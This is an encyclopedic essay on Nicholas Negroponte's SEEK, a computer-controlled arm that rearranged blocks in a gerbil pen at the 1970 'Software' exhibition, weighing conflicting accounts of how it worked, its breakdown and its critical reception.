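# Nicholas Negroponte's SEEK: the computer, the blocks and the gerbils at the 1970 "Software" exhibition

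## What SEEK was and how it worked

SEEK was an installation in which a computer-controlled arm arranged small metal-plated blocks in a pen of gerbils. Nicholas Negroponte, a 26-year-old architect at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made it with his research team, the Architecture Machine Group. They showed it at the Jewish Museum in New York from 16 September to 8 November 1970, in the exhibition "Software", organised by the critic Jack Burnham. The computer held a record of where every block should stand. Whenever the gerbils pushed blocks out of place, it had to either restore the old arrangement or accept the new one. The pen was a toy version of responsive architecture, in which buildings or rooms sense their occupants and change to suit them. The machine broke down during the exhibition, and by several accounts the gerbils fared badly.

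### The Architecture Machine Group

Negroponte founded the group with Leon Groisser, who taught structures at MIT. Nick Axel dates the founding to 1967 in *Terms and Conditions* (2019), his interview with Negroponte, while the historian Molly Wright Steenson gives 1968 in *Misfits and architecture machines*. The group later became part of the MIT Media Lab.

In *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines* (1969), Negroponte used the term "architecture machine" for a computer that could learn about architecture and work with an architect as a partner. He reasoned that if a designer gives a computer step-by-step instructions, the designer is the author of the resulting design. If the instructions only tell the computer how to look for a method, authorship is ambiguous. If the computer can find a way of finding a method, he thought, the answer probably belongs to the machine.

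This came from his complaint that his own profession could not cope with large problems, which were too complex, and ignored small ones, which architects thought too particular to matter. Negroponte cited an estimate that the design professions were involved in less than 5 per cent of the housing built in the United States. He hoped that a machine could attend to the small and constantly changing needs of each resident, which no architect had time for. A few years later, in *Soft Architecture Machines*, Negroponte (1975) took a more radical position than partnership. He called the architect in most cases an "unnecessary and cumbersome" middleman and proposed that computers would serve the architect's main functions best. In the last chapter, he imagined people living inside architecture machines.

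The group's first major program, URBAN5 (1967), let an architect plan with ten-foot cubes and discuss the plan with the computer through drawings and ordinary language. Steenson reports that Negroponte judged it a failure because it could not adapt and its dialogue was too primitive.

Negroponte thought part of the trouble was that computers had almost no senses. Whatever a computer held about a street or a building had first passed through a designer's eyes, brain and hands, then a keyboard or a light pen, and he argued that information was lost at each step. A machine that looked for itself would avoid those losses. It might also pick up things nobody had thought to tell it, and so be able to question the designer. His 1969 article describes an early attempt at such a machine, which he and Groisser worked on with Anthony Platt and the AI researcher Seymour Papert, with money from the Ford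 Foundation. The computer was to look at ten block models, each the solution to a simple design problem, and then produce its own solution to an eleventh problem.

By 1970 Negroponte wanted computers not just to see but to seek information from the physical world on their own initiative. He thought they would need sensors and "effectors", devices that act on the world. SEEK had both. Steenson lists it as the robot arm of the group's later computer system, which also had a camera on wheels called GROPE.

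### A research machine among works of art

Burnham met Negroponte while on a fellowship at MIT's Center for Advanced Visual Studies in 1968 and 1969, and later invited his group to take part in "Software", according to *Jack Burnham*, a chapter on the critic's theories. Burnham believed that art was moving away from objects and towards systems, meaning sets of relationships that change in response to events inside and outside them. He drew on cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves through feedback. SEEK, in which gerbils disturbed blocks and a machine responded, fits his description of a system better than most sculpture does.

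The artist Les Levine had suggested the show's title to Burnham as a metaphor. Shanken's *In Forming Software* (2014) explains that the painted canvas or carved stone corresponds to a computer's hardware, and the idea or procedure behind it to the software. Burnham wanted to exhibit ideas and procedures, so he put works by conceptual artists next to displays of technology and made "no distinction between art and non-art". Hans Haacke contributed a computer terminal that asked visitors about themselves and their opinions and tallied the answers. Ted Nelson and Ned Woodman supplied an electronic catalogue that was, Shanken writes, the first public showing of hypertext. SEEK could therefore be included even though it was research. Burnham wanted visitors to bring their expectations of art to things that were not art, and vice versa, and to notice where those expectations did not fit.

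Burnham and the machine's builders seem to have had different ideas of what it was for. Studio International's reviewer (*New York commentary*, 1970) thought SEEK among the most powerful exhibits in the show, but found Burnham's account of it strange. Burnham presented it as an attempt to learn from gerbils how people react to a changing environment. The reviewer saw it as an experiment on the computer, testing how the "grappler" would cope when something shifted the blocks it had arranged. Negroponte's own statement of purpose supports the reviewer's reading. He wrote that SEEK was meant to demonstrate what a computer does when the real blocks no longer match its stored picture of them, and that the gerbils were there to create this mismatch. Burnham also called SEEK the first piece of computer art, because he considered it a paradigm for the idea of making art. The reviewer was not persuaded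 that rearranging two-inch blocks had much in common with what an artist does.

### The pen, the blocks and the arm

Negroponte describes five hundred two-inch, metal-plated cubes. Closed Worlds' *SEEK* gives the same number and specifies zinc plating and a Plexiglas container. Steenson, in a 2015 essay that Axel quotes in *Terms and Conditions*, describes four hundred "silvered wooden blocks". Negroponte's number is the better one to use because he built SEEK. The descriptions of the material are compatible, since a wooden cube can be plated with metal. The first blocks had metal only on top, but the arm lifted them with an electromagnet, which cannot grip bare wood, so the group covered the other sides after the gerbils began knocking blocks over.

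The arm travelled on a frame above the pen. It could stack, align and sort the blocks. Negroponte mentions a plastic corner that straightened crooked ones.

The sources disagree more seriously about how the computer located the blocks. A September 1972 article in *Electronics Australia* describes seven pressure-sensing inputs at the end of the arm, which would mean that SEEK worked by touch and detected a displaced block only when the arm reached it. Van Ameijde's *The Architecture Machine Revisited* describes a camera watching the blocks and a computer processing the images. SEEK probably worked by touch, since the 1972 article is more precise and van Ameijde was writing nearly half a century later. The group was also working on machine vision in those years, so he could easily have mixed up the two lines of research.

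Nobody seems to have carefully recorded the number of gerbils. Negroponte, who says he chose gerbils for their curiosity, calls them a colony, and Steenson calls them a "horde". The critic Thomas Hess mentioned four in a December 1970 Art News editorial. Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague and a founder of AI research at MIT, remembered them as guinea pigs in a late interview, though he admitted he could not recall what the project was for.

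SEEK was also called Blocksworld, according to both Closed Worlds and a short note titled *Seek*. The name came from AI research, where a blocks world is a tabletop of toy blocks, real or simulated, that a program must rearrange or answer questions about. Minsky and Papert's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* names it as one of their two main experimental settings, along with children's stories, and rates both above the puzzles, games and theorem-proving of earlier years. Blocks worlds appealed to researchers because a program could hold a complete description of one, including which blocks were on the table and which were on other blocks. At MIT between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated box of blocks with its user and moved them on request. SHRDLU's description of the blocks could hardly go out of date because they existed only inside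 the computer, whereas SEEK used real blocks that the gerbils could also move.

### What the computer did with a moved block

The computer's memory held a three-dimensional model of the pen, which gave each block a place in a strictly rectilinear arrangement. When a gerbil bumped a block, the model did not change. The computer detected a mismatch only when its sensors registered a block where the model had none, or a gap where the model had a block.

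When a block was not where the computer's record had it, SEEK either moved the block back or changed the record to match. Negroponte gave the rule for this in a picture caption. The machine realigned a block that was "slightly askew". If a block was "substantially dislocated", the arm straightened it in its new position, "on the assumption that the gerbils wanted it there". Over time, he wrote, this produced a constantly changing architecture that reflected how the animals used the place.

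To state the rule with symbols instead of his adverbs, let *p* be the position of a block in the stored model, *q* the position where the arm finds it, *d* the distance between them, and *T* a cut-off.

- If *d* is less than *T*, the arm straightens the block at *p*, and the record stays as it was.
- If *d* is equal to *T* or more, the arm straightens the block at *q*, and *q* replaces *p* in the record.

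Some of this is reconstruction. Negroponte gives no value for *T*, and "askew" may refer to a block's angle as much as to its distance from its place. He also does not mention updating the record, but the second response makes little sense without it, because the same block would count as out of place again on the arm's next visit.

In the Electronics Australia article, by contrast, the computer was supposed to keep the original plan intact if possible, but its more important task was to manage unexpected events. Its reactions "were based on probabilities", and it could "either correct or amplify (not both)" the dislocations the gerbils caused. Van Ameijde, who quotes this passage and credits it to Rowe, adds a third version. In it, SEEK had no fixed blueprint but amplified whatever the gerbils did, and an ideal arrangement was supposed to emerge from this interaction.

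The caption and the magazine both describe a stored arrangement and two opposite responses, one that restores the arrangement and one that accepts the animals' changes. They differ on how the program chose between them. In Negroponte's caption, the choice depends on how far the block has moved, while in the magazine it depends in some way on probability. A program could combine the two if it were more likely to accept a move the farther the block had gone, and the caption would then be a simplified description of it. Neither account contains evidence that the program worked that way.

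"Amplify" is harder to fit in. Accepting a displacement means leaving the block where the gerbil put it, while amplifying it means taking the change further, perhaps by sliding the block on in the same direction or shifting its neighbours to match. The magazine's writer may have used "amplify" loosely to mean "accept". Alternatively, "not both" may describe a setting, with the group running the program in either a correcting mode or an amplifying mode. Neither explanation can be confirmed without the program, and the two accounts can be reconciled only in part. Where they differ, the caption is the better source because it comes from the man who led the work, though he finished the book almost two years after the exhibition closed.

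Van Ameijde's claim that SEEK had no blueprint contradicts the passage he quotes, which refers to a model in the computer's core memory. SEEK had a plan at every moment, but a weaker version of his claim holds if it recorded the moves it accepted, because it then had no fixed final plan.

Under Negroponte's rule, the positions in SEEK's memory change, but the way it judges the next disturbance does not. The caption therefore does not support the claim in Closed Worlds that SEEK went beyond executing instructions to learning and prediction.

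### An example with invented distances

Suppose the stored model records a block as 10 inches from the left wall of the pen, and the cut-off is 1 inch. These figures and the events in the table are invented.

| What happens | Where the arm finds the block | What the arm does | Position then on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gerbil brushes past the block | 10.3 inches | Straightens it and returns it to 10 inches | 10 inches |
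| A gerbil shoves the block aside to widen a passage | 13 inches | Straightens it at 13 inches | 13 inches |
| A gerbil jumps off a stack and hits the block by accident | 13 inches | Straightens it at 13 inches | 13 inches |

SEEK responds the same way to a deliberate shove and an accidental collision. Its rule uses only the block's recorded position, 10 inches, and the position where it is found, 13 inches, and these are the same in both cases. The assumption that the gerbils wanted the block in its new place is therefore correct for the shove but wrong for the collision. The opposite error is just as possible. If a gerbil carefully moves a block 0.3 inches because that is all it needs, SEEK will move it back.

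Whether the arm puts a block back also depends on when it gets there. Suppose a gerbil pushes the same block 0.4 inches to the right three times. If the arm comes by after each push, it moves the block back each time. If it comes by only after the third, the block is 1.2 inches out of place, which is over the cut-off, so the arm leaves it there. With one arm and several hundred blocks, long gaps between visits would have been hard to avoid.

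The probabilities in the Electronics Australia account would not change this much. If the computer accepted a 3-inch displacement eight times in ten and reversed it the other two, the same odds would apply to the shove and the collision. The arm might accept one and reverse the other, but only by chance, not because of what either gerbil was trying to do. Even a camera would not have been enough by itself. It could in principle have caught a gerbil pushing, but in van Ameijde's description the computer used it to analyse the cubes.

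## What happened to the machine and the gerbils

The rule for moved blocks describes what Negroponte intended SEEK to do, but how it behaved during its eight weeks at the Jewish Museum is much harder to establish. Closed Worlds notes that no published results explained what the machine had learned from the gerbils, and none of the people who wrote about SEEK cites a log of repairs or a record of the animals' health. Later writers also tend to confuse three possible failures, though evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. The equipment could stop working, the program could run but fall behind the gerbils, or the animals could come to harm.

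### The computer that failed was probably not SEEK's

"Software" opened with its main computer out of order. The critic Dore Ashton, whom Monoskop's *Software (exhibition)* identifies as Studio International's reviewer, went to the press preview. Her review, *Software—Everywhere* (1970), says that a "mother computer" was supposed to run nine terminals on which visitors could read the electronic catalogue. It was not working at the preview or when she telephoned more than twenty-four hours later.

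Shanken (1998), in *The House That Jack Built*, wrote that the machine was out of service for a full month, more than half the run of the show. He identified it as a Digital Equipment Corporation PDP-8 and blamed its software. In his 2014 revision, Shanken called it a PDP-9 instead. He added that Burnham blamed the programmer, while rumours ranged from sabotage to an accident by a custodian.

The PDP-8 probably did not control SEEK, although Shanken wrote in 1998 that it controlled "many of the works". Ashton saw the show while the PDP-8 was down, yet her Studio International (1970) review mentions "the scurrying gerbils and the baffled grappler" and describes SEEK's computer as able to pick up blocks, sort them and build with them. She complained about what the outage had kept her from trying, but did not include SEEK. The 1972 Electronics Australia article calls SEEK a "simple computer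 system" and describes the arm as belonging to its computer, so the group probably brought a computer along with the pen. None of these writers connects SEEK to the PDP-8. This is not proof, because none of them names the model that ran SEEK, and Ashton could have taken her description of the arm from the catalogue without seeing it move.

The mother computer did not run every other piece in the show. In *The RESISTORS and the Software Show at the Jewish Museum*, the R.E.S.I.S.T.O.R.S., a group of young programmers who helped prepare the exhibition, recall writing the software for a piece by the artist Carl Fernbach-Flarsheim, which ran on a Varian 620/I. They say the museum was so warm that the Varian would not work until someone put a block of dry ice under it.

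The artist Agnes Denes gave a less favorable account in an open letter that Studio International (1970) printed in December. The computer for her piece stood in the hottest room of the museum, kept breaking down and was removed from the show after a few days. She and Fernbach-Flarsheim had expected four computers and got one, so this was probably the same Varian. If so, the people who had programmed the machine remembered it far more fondly than the artist who had relied on it. Memories of SEEK could be biased in the same way.

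### The wider collapse of "Software"

The critic Lucy Lippard and twelve participants in the exhibition signed a statement supporting Denes. They called the show "almost totally inoperative" and thought it absurd that it would still travel. Studio International (1970) had announced in October that the exhibition would open at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 16 December and stay until 14 February.

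The Washington showing never took place, although Monoskop lists it as if it had. Shanken wrote in 2014 that the Smithsonian declined the show, while Kathryn Farley, in a 2007 essay on another exhibitor, Sonia Sheridan, blamed fire damage. Whatever the reason, Negroponte's group lost the chance to repair SEEK and watch it again in a second run.

The exhibition also went far over budget. The Jewish Theological Seminary rescued the museum but turned it away from experimental art, and Karl Katz, the director who had invited Burnham, lost his job. *Expanding Systems* quotes a 2013 email in which Burnham's friend Robert Horvitz recalled that Burnham saw the show as "a humiliating fiasco". According to McCray's history of the exhibition, *Art Out of Order* (2022), many critics at the time dismissed it as a technical and aesthetic disaster, although it has since become a touchstone for people who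 combine technology with art.

These troubles make it more plausible that SEEK broke down, but they are not evidence that it did. Lippard and the artists were protesting how Denes was treated and had no reason to list the exhibits that worked.

### The broken arm

The direct evidence that SEEK broke down comes from Thomas Hess's editorial "Gerbils ex Machina", in the December 1970 issue of Art News, which later writers quote in pieces. According to Closed Worlds, Hess described the gerbils as getting the better of the machine at first, riding on the arm and making paths through the blocks, though they did not nest in them. Later they "were pressed together with ennui" and terror, like "shipwreck victims after 30 days in an open boat". An unsigned summary of the editorial adds that they were cowering before the computer's broken arm, covered in their own excrement. Hess ended by writing, as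 a warning, that artists who become seriously involved with technology might remember "what happened to four charming gerbils".

Hess was writing a satirical warning, and the boredom and terror are his interpretation of how the animals felt. The broken arm and the dirt are more credible, because visitors could see both and the museum or the MIT group could have contradicted him in print if he had made them up. Kenneth Baker, who reviewed the show for Artforum in the same month, also found broken machinery, which he joked had "fallen into disrepair (or risen to it)". As quoted by rcmparis in *Leonardo Papers*, the remark does not single out SEEK.

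If the arm was working when Ashton saw it at the preview and broken when Hess did, it failed between mid-September and 8 November. Hess's thirty days in an open boat are a figure of speech and do not help date the failure. The quoted passages also do not show what went wrong, since a jammed carriage, a burnt-out electromagnet or a computer fault would each have stopped the arm.

After the breakdown, the arm no longer responded to the gerbils, and they were living among loose blocks in a glass box that apparently no one had cleaned. Their misery at that stage may be evidence of neglect, but it does not show how they fared while the machine was working.

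### Whether the program could keep up

Even while it worked, the arm may not have kept up with the gerbils. Cynthia Goodman's *Digital Visions* (1987) says the gerbils often outwitted the computer and created "total disarray". The 1972 Electronics Australia article describes them as continually "toppling towers". Steenson writes that they threw the blocks into chaos while SEEK tried to keep track, and The R.E.S.I.S.T.O.R.S. remember the arm stacking blocks and the gerbils knocking them down.

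Negroponte had put the gerbils there to cause disorder, so disorder alone was not a failure. The program would have failed if the animals moved blocks faster than the arm could deal with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gerbils displaced 60 blocks an hour and the arm dealt with 40. The backlog would grow by up to 20 blocks an hour. After eight hours, the computer's stored model would have the wrong positions for as many as 160 of the 500 blocks, and the arm might try to put a block down where another already stood.

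Nobody seems to have published either rate, and it is unclear whether the arm ran at night, when the museum was closed but the gerbils were presumably still in the pen. Goodman was writing seventeen years after the exhibition, and the Electronics Australia article came out almost two years after it closed. Ashton had just come from the museum, but "baffled" was a joke about the machine rather than a measurement. There is good evidence that the gerbils kept disrupting the blocks, but the claim that they overwhelmed the program, while plausible, rests on impressions.

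"Outwitted" is also misleading for some of what happened. The stored model recorded where blocks were, and nobody describes it as recording where gerbils were. The program had no strategy for animals, so a gerbil riding on the arm had not defeated one. The clearest case of the gerbils doing something the designers hadn't anticipated was tipping blocks over, which forced the group to plate every side.

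### Fighting and deaths

Later writers quote Hess describing frightened, dirty animals that were still alive. His remark about "what happened to" them may refer only to the conditions he had just described, although it sounds ominous.

The claim that the gerbils fought comes from Shanken, who wrote in his 1998 list of the exhibition's disasters that they "attacked each other". He gave no source, but he was in a good position to know. He had corresponded with Burnham that April, and his later essay cites Burnham's unpublished notes in the Jewish Museum's archives. He could have heard about the fighting from Burnham or found it in a document, but readers can't check.

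The 2014 version of Shanken's essay keeps the computer failure but omits the fighting, without explaining why. Shanken had rebuilt the essay around three artists, Levine, Haacke and Joseph Kosuth, and may have cut the gerbils for space, so the omission need not be a retraction. rcmparis repeats that the gerbils "began attacking each other", again without a source. The sentence comes directly after the account of the PDP-8's month-long failure, as it does in Shanken's essay, so it probably repeats his claim and should not count as independent evidence.

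Steenson made the most serious claim, writing in her 2015 essay that SEEK "tended to kill the gerbils". Nick Axel quoted this to Negroponte in their 2019 interview and said that the personal dialogue Negroponte had envisioned had failed. Negroponte's printed reply does not address the deaths. He said he had just seen his book *The Architecture Machine* for the first time in a very long time, and that he rarely heard people talk about these subjects. Axel then turned to why historians were interested in the period, and neither man mentioned the gerbils again.

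Negroponte was better placed than almost anyone to deny that his machine had killed animals, but he did not do so in the published text. It would be wrong to treat this as an admission, because Axel had made several points in one long remark without ending on a question, and magazines often cut interviews before printing them.

Axel's quotation from Steenson gives no number, date or cause for the deaths, and it is unclear whether Steenson meant that the arm killed the gerbils or that they died while living in the installation. "Tended to" implies that it happened more than once. If the colony never had more than four gerbils, as Hess's editorial might suggest, repeated deaths would mean that the group kept replacing them. Hess's four could also have been the survivors of a larger colony.

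Several causes of death are physically possible. If the arm found blocks by touch, it could have come down on a gerbil and registered it as a block. A falling tower could also have hurt the animals, since a solid two-inch wooden cube weighs roughly as much as an adult gerbil. Fighting or neglect after the breakdown could have killed them too. No eyewitness quoted in these accounts reports seeing a gerbil die in any of these ways.

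The witnesses who mention no harm to the gerbils are not conclusive either. Ashton visited at the very beginning, before much could have gone wrong. The R.E.S.I.S.T.O.R.S., who remember SEEK as a highlight, were recalling it long afterwards and wrongly place the exhibition in the summer. According to ZKM's *Lutz Dammbeck*, a gerbil died during a showing of Dammbeck's much later replica, but that is not evidence of what happened in 1970.

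The sources therefore establish only that the gerbils disrupted the blocks and that much of the equipment in "Software" failed. Hess's editorial makes it very likely that SEEK's arm also broke, leaving the animals in a filthy pen. Whether they fought or died is unresolved, because Shanken and Steenson make different claims and no known eyewitness confirms either. So far, nothing supports the story that the arm itself killed them, or the claim that the program's rule for moved blocks caused any deaths. The Jewish Museum's archives may be the best place to look for an answer.

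## The view that SEEK was a useful experiment in responsive machines

The case for SEEK starts from Negroponte's purpose, which was to show how a computer responds when its record of the blocks is wrong. The disorder the gerbils caused was therefore SEEK's input, much as a typed question was for URBAN5. If the gerbils had left the blocks in place, there would have been no response to test.

Any computer that works from a stored description of a place will be wrong as soon as someone moves something. Negroponte cited an argument from the Stanford Research Institute that it is cheaper to build a robot that gets its facts from the real world than to store a useful model of that world. A SEEK built on this principle would never have had an outdated record. But it also could not have detected that a gerbil had moved a block, because it would have had only the block's current position and no stored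 model to compare it with.

### Why a computer would need an arm

Negroponte wanted to give computers senses partly because information is lost when a designer describes a building to a machine. He gave another reason in his text for the exhibition catalogue, which Shepard (2018) quotes in *ARC 605*, the outline of an architecture course that starts from SEEK. Negroponte wrote that if computers are to be our friends, "they must understand our metaphors". He added that they would also need an artificial intelligence that could cope with human needs that change unpredictably and depend on context.

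Negroponte used "metaphors" to mean the way designers grasp qualities of a place that they cannot easily measure. A person who calls a room warm or a roof heavy draws on years of touching and lifting things. In *Soft Architecture Machines*, he asked whether an educated porpoise could understand *Gone with the Wind*. A computer that received only typed symbols was in a similar position. He believed, absurd as it might seem, that a machine needed a body like his own to share in intelligent behavior. SEEK's arm was a very small part of such a body, and it let the computer find out about blocks and move them without a person describing them first.

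Negroponte ultimately wanted a built environment "responsive to me and to you, individually", which he considered as important a right as a good education. He complained that the United States government had put money into building technology, especially for housing, but almost none into the design process, so the country was learning to build "the same junk cheaper and faster". He proposed instead a computer that dealt directly with each resident.

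Negroponte distinguished responsive buildings from other adaptable ones. A flexible room suits several activities because its designer has committed to as little as possible. A manipulative one lets the occupants change it themselves, by closing a curtain or moving a wall. A responsive building initiates the change itself, based on some computation. Negroponte knew of very few examples. SEEK was a very small one, because the gerbils had no controls and the arm acted on whatever it found.

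### Ashton's dispute with Burnham

The most thoughtful defense of SEEK from the time is Dore Ashton's review in Studio International of November 1970. She called the questions it raised "urgently significant" and thought Burnham deserved credit for showing such an experiment to the public. But she thought he was wrong to treat the gerbils as its subjects, whose behavior might teach architects about people, because she saw the computer as the subject.

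Ashton quoted Negroponte's remark that the distinction between an input-output device and a "sensor-effector" was still unclear and unresearched. A keyboard and a printer carry messages between a computer and a person, whereas a sensor and an arm let the computer examine and alter things itself. Ashton considered this difference very important because, she wrote, the device would have "drastic implications for human existence" once the "grappler" could handle three-dimensional problems at more than a rudimentary level.

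The known details of the design support her. To learn how gerbils adapt, the group would have had to record where the animals ran and slept, and whether their habits changed after the arm moved a block. No account of SEEK mentions such records, and the computer's model contained only blocks. Even good records of gerbils would have been weak evidence about people. Burnham's version did have some basis. The 1972 Electronics Australia article describes the exhibit as showing the problems that arise when living things interact with a machine that is part of their environment, which makes the animals' side of the encounter matter too. But showing those problems is different from measuring how an animal adapts to them.

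Ashton's praise was for the question. She had been to the press preview, when SEEK could hardly have produced any results to judge.

### The verdicts of 1972 and 1998

The Electronics Australia article conceded that SEEK was "trivial and simple" but argued that it went beyond existing machines, which could not respond to the unpredictable nature of people or animals. This is too generous, since an ordinary elevator already answered unpredictable calls. SEEK was new in a narrower sense, because the gerbils could rearrange the same blocks that the machine was arranging, and the program had to take account of their changes. The article's enthusiasm also owed much to the group's larger ambition, a design system so easy to talk to that it might "make every man his own architect".

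In his 1998 essay, Shanken interpreted SEEK as an early example of "intelligent architecture", which by then interested designers internationally. He wrote that it reconfigured itself in response to the gerbils "at least in theory". With that qualification, his claim is about the history of an idea and would hold even if the arm had hardly worked. Shepard takes much the same position, calling SEEK a "spectacular failure" that still set the stage for later experiments in responsive architecture. *CityScopeAR* (2019), a paper on a platform for involving the public in urban design, presents SEEK as a forerunner that was meant to turn using a computer into a dialogue.

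The most concrete sign of SEEK's influence is *Data-driven Urban Design* (van Ameijde, 2022). Van Ameijde divided SEEK's operation into scanning a place, analysing the data, deciding what to change and making the change, and then tried the first steps on a public housing estate in Hong Kong. Four observers recorded just under 600 positions of people in the estate's open spaces on a weekday and a Sunday. Van Ameijde also proposed but did not build a permanent system that would add facilities where people used them to capacity and cut back those that stood empty.

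So SEEK gave later designers a question and a memorable illustration of it, but none of these writers takes from SEEK a measurement or a method that the group had shown to work.

### What would have counted as success

Stability is the wrong test for what Negroponte was trying to do, although according to van Ameijde, people considered SEEK a technical failure because it reached no stable outcome. By his account the arrangement kept changing with the animals' use of the pen, and the blocks could hardly have settled unless the gerbils had stopped moving.

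The standard implied by Negroponte's own description is too easy to meet, however. If the group had switched the arm off, the blocks would have stayed wherever the gerbils left them, and the arrangement would have reflected the animals' use of the pen at least as faithfully. The computer straightened blocks and put back those that had moved only a little, neither of which was obviously useful to the gerbils.

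A better test would have checked the assumption behind the program's rule, that gerbils who pushed a block far enough wanted it in its new position. The group could have had the arm accept a random half of these large moves and reverse the rest. Suppose that within a day the gerbils had disturbed 20 of every 100 blocks left in their new positions and 60 of every 100 put back (both figures are invented). The new positions would then have suited the gerbils better in at least one respect, since the blocks were less in their way. That would not prove that the gerbils had meant to move them, because an accidental knock can also clear a path. If the two figures had been the same, there would have been no reason to prefer the rule to putting every block back.

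Success is much easier to judge in another structure Negroponte discusses, an inflatable children's crèche by Sean Wellesley-Miller. Photocells at the entrance counted the children going in and out, and a compressor made the structure larger or smaller to match. Negroponte thought its computations "hardly symptomatic of intelligent behavior", but its purpose was clear, and anyone could see whether it was big enough for the children inside. SEEK was meant to give the gerbils the arrangement they wanted, and nobody had a way of finding out what that was.

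Closed Worlds credits SEEK with exploring the possibility of automated building, but there is no published report of the results. Negroponte's caption states the outcome in one sentence and gives no counts. The group may have learned things it never wrote up, and a museum is a poor place for a controlled trial. Still, without a comparison or a record of what happened, SEEK was a demonstration rather than a scientific experiment. It could show visitors that a machine might accept changes made by its occupants, but not that this made the occupants better off.

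### Negroponte's own doubts

By the summer of 1972, when he finished *Soft Architecture Machines*, Negroponte had become critical of this line of work. He wrote that in the late 1960s the group had concentrated on giving machines access to the physical world. The goals might be noble, but the researchers had been driven by "blind faith" that the sensors and effectors would "magically fall into place". He also thought that playing with such devices could be a way to put off the hard questions about intelligence, as puzzle-solving was for other AI researchers. He did not name SEEK in this passage, but the criticism fits it, and his pictures of SEEK come immediately before.

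He also admitted to "nagging doubts about what constitutes a good experiment". The group now had a handsome set of machines, and too often spent its time improving them instead of trying to understand architecture or intelligence. Steenson quotes this admission in *Misfits and architecture machines* and suggests that the group's computer system, including SEEK's arm, was perhaps "a failure of its own success".

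Negroponte thought the thermostat was a bad model for a responsive building, though other architects took it as the natural one. He objected that a thermostat cannot change its own criteria, so it will hold a room at 72 degrees even when someone in it is ill and needs more warmth. He also objected that it takes no account of how its responses turn out. From the available descriptions, SEEK's program seems to have had both faults. Its rule for moved blocks stayed the same throughout, and nothing suggests that it checked whether a gerbil pushed the same block again.

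Negroponte preferred to start with the elevator. Some elevators of the time had a weight sensor in the floor and ignored further calls once the load passed a limit, which he considered a rare everyday case of "trivial-but-serious computing". SEEK's rule also used a threshold, but for displacement instead of weight. He then imagined a more sophisticated elevator going down full, with one passenger due to get out at the fifth floor and two people waiting there. It would detect that only one of them could fit and ask the two to decide who should get in.

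### The three models of a user

Negroponte then turned to machines that model their users. After working with the cybernetician Gordon Pask, he had proposed in 1972, with Groisser and James Taggart, that a computer working with a person needs three models. The proposal concerned HUNCH, a program for interpreting freehand sketches, but Negroponte extended it to houses in *Soft Architecture Machines*.

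Imagine a room whose computer can move the furniture, and a resident named Ana.

1. **The computer's model of the user.** The computer has learned that Ana works at her desk by the window every morning.
2. **The computer's model of the user's model of the computer.** Ana expects the computer to return the desk to the window overnight, and the computer has worked out that she expects this. When she leaves the desk in the middle of the floor one evening, it does not conclude that she wants it there.
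3. **The computer's model of the user's model of the computer's model of the user.** Ana thinks the computer has her down as someone who always works by the window. Before a party, she therefore tells it to leave the desk where it is. The computer can infer that she spoke up because she expected it to follow her usual habit, so it treats the request as an exception and goes back to the window the next day.

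Negroponte expected the first model to make no predictions at the start, and then to make predictions that were often wrong, like people's guesses about a new acquaintance. The second model could develop only from correct guesses. He suspected that the third would be crucial to learning about a person, and thought that one party really knows another when the third model almost matches the first.

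SEEK lacked all three. The closest it came to the first was the assumption that a gerbil that pushed a block a long way wanted it there. But the programmers had supplied this guess in advance for every gerbil, and nothing the animals did could correct it. A real model of a gerbil might have included, for example, the fact that it cleared the same passage every night. The second would have required an estimate of whether the gerbils expected the arm to put blocks back, and nobody describes the program as making one.

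Gerbils were poorly suited to testing the third requirement, since there is little reason to think that a gerbil has any idea how a computer models it. They were good at creating disorder, so they could test whether a machine coped with it, but they could not test much of what Negroponte soon decided a responsive house would need. He had not formulated these requirements when the group built SEEK, so they show how far his thinking had moved since then, rather than a standard the group had failed to meet.

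He conceded that researchers knew even less about building the three models into a house than into a sketching program, and he asked for more caution with houses, since nobody wanted a "genius-house" that nagged and bullied its occupants. Mark Lavin, one of the group's students, began work on the first model with GREET, a doorway meant to recognise people walking through it by features such as height, weight and stride. It had 280 photocells for detecting a person's profile, but the project ended early. In his 2019 interview, Negroponte recalled that participatory architecture had held the group's attention for only a couple of years. The group's lasting interest was in making computers easier to use.

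## The view that SEEK misread or controlled its inhabitants

SEEK's critics have made two distinct objections. One is that the machine misunderstood the gerbils, because it acted on its programmers' guesses about what the animals wanted. The other is that it controlled them, because its program treated living things as disturbances to correct. A program based on better knowledge of gerbils would have addressed the first objection but could have strengthened the second, because a machine that can predict what an animal will do can more easily stop it.

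### Guessing what the gerbils wanted

Cynthia Goodman argued in *Digital Visions* that SEEK's designers misunderstood the gerbils. She wrote that after the animals disrupted the blocks, the arm rebuilt them in a way that its programmers believed followed the gerbils' objectives, but that the designers had not anticipated how the gerbils would react.

Goodman's account mixes a mistake about what gerbils want with a failure to predict what they do. A pet owner can know that a gerbil likes to dig without knowing where it will dig tonight. The disorder in the pen is evidence only of the failure to predict, because gerbils jump about and would probably have knocked blocks over even in a layout that suited them.

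Closed Worlds argues that SEEK strayed from its original goal, an environment that adapts to the whims of its occupants. Besides the lack of published results, it lists two "key failures": the arm affected the gerbils' minds more obviously than their surroundings, and the gerbils outsmarted the machine by climbing on the arm. The claim about their minds is weaker, because the evidence that the gerbils were bored and terrified is Hess's satirical editorial, whereas the arm plainly did move blocks. The climbing is more revealing because it shows that the arm, which was built to rearrange the gerbils' surroundings, was part of those surroundings for the gerbils.

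The newsletter writer rcmparis describes SEEK as a computer "trying and failing to model the desires of its inhabitants", but the available descriptions suggest that it never tried. To infer what a gerbil wants, a program needs evidence that could count against its guess, such as whether the gerbil uses the gap it has opened, or pushes the block again after the arm has put it back. Negroponte's rule used only the distance a block had moved. The program and the arm's movements would have been the same if his caption had left out wants and said only that the arm leaves a block in its new place once the block has moved far enough.

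SEEK therefore labelled the displacement of blocks as what the gerbils wanted, without inferring their wants. So the criticism that it misunderstood them applies partly to the caption, in which Negroponte described a rule about blocks as if it were a rule about gerbils.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll's older distinction between an animal's *Umgebung* and its *Umwelt* helps to explain what the program was missing. Sven Lütticken discusses it in *Abstract Habitats* (2015), an essay on art made with live animals. The *Umgebung* is the surroundings as an outside observer would describe them, and the *Umwelt* is the world as the animal perceives and uses it. In Uexküll's example, a hermit crab meets a sea anemone. If the crab's shell is bare, it tries to plant the anemone on the shell as protection. If it has no shell, it tries to crawl inside the anemone. If it already carries anemones and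 has gone hungry too long, it treats this one as food.

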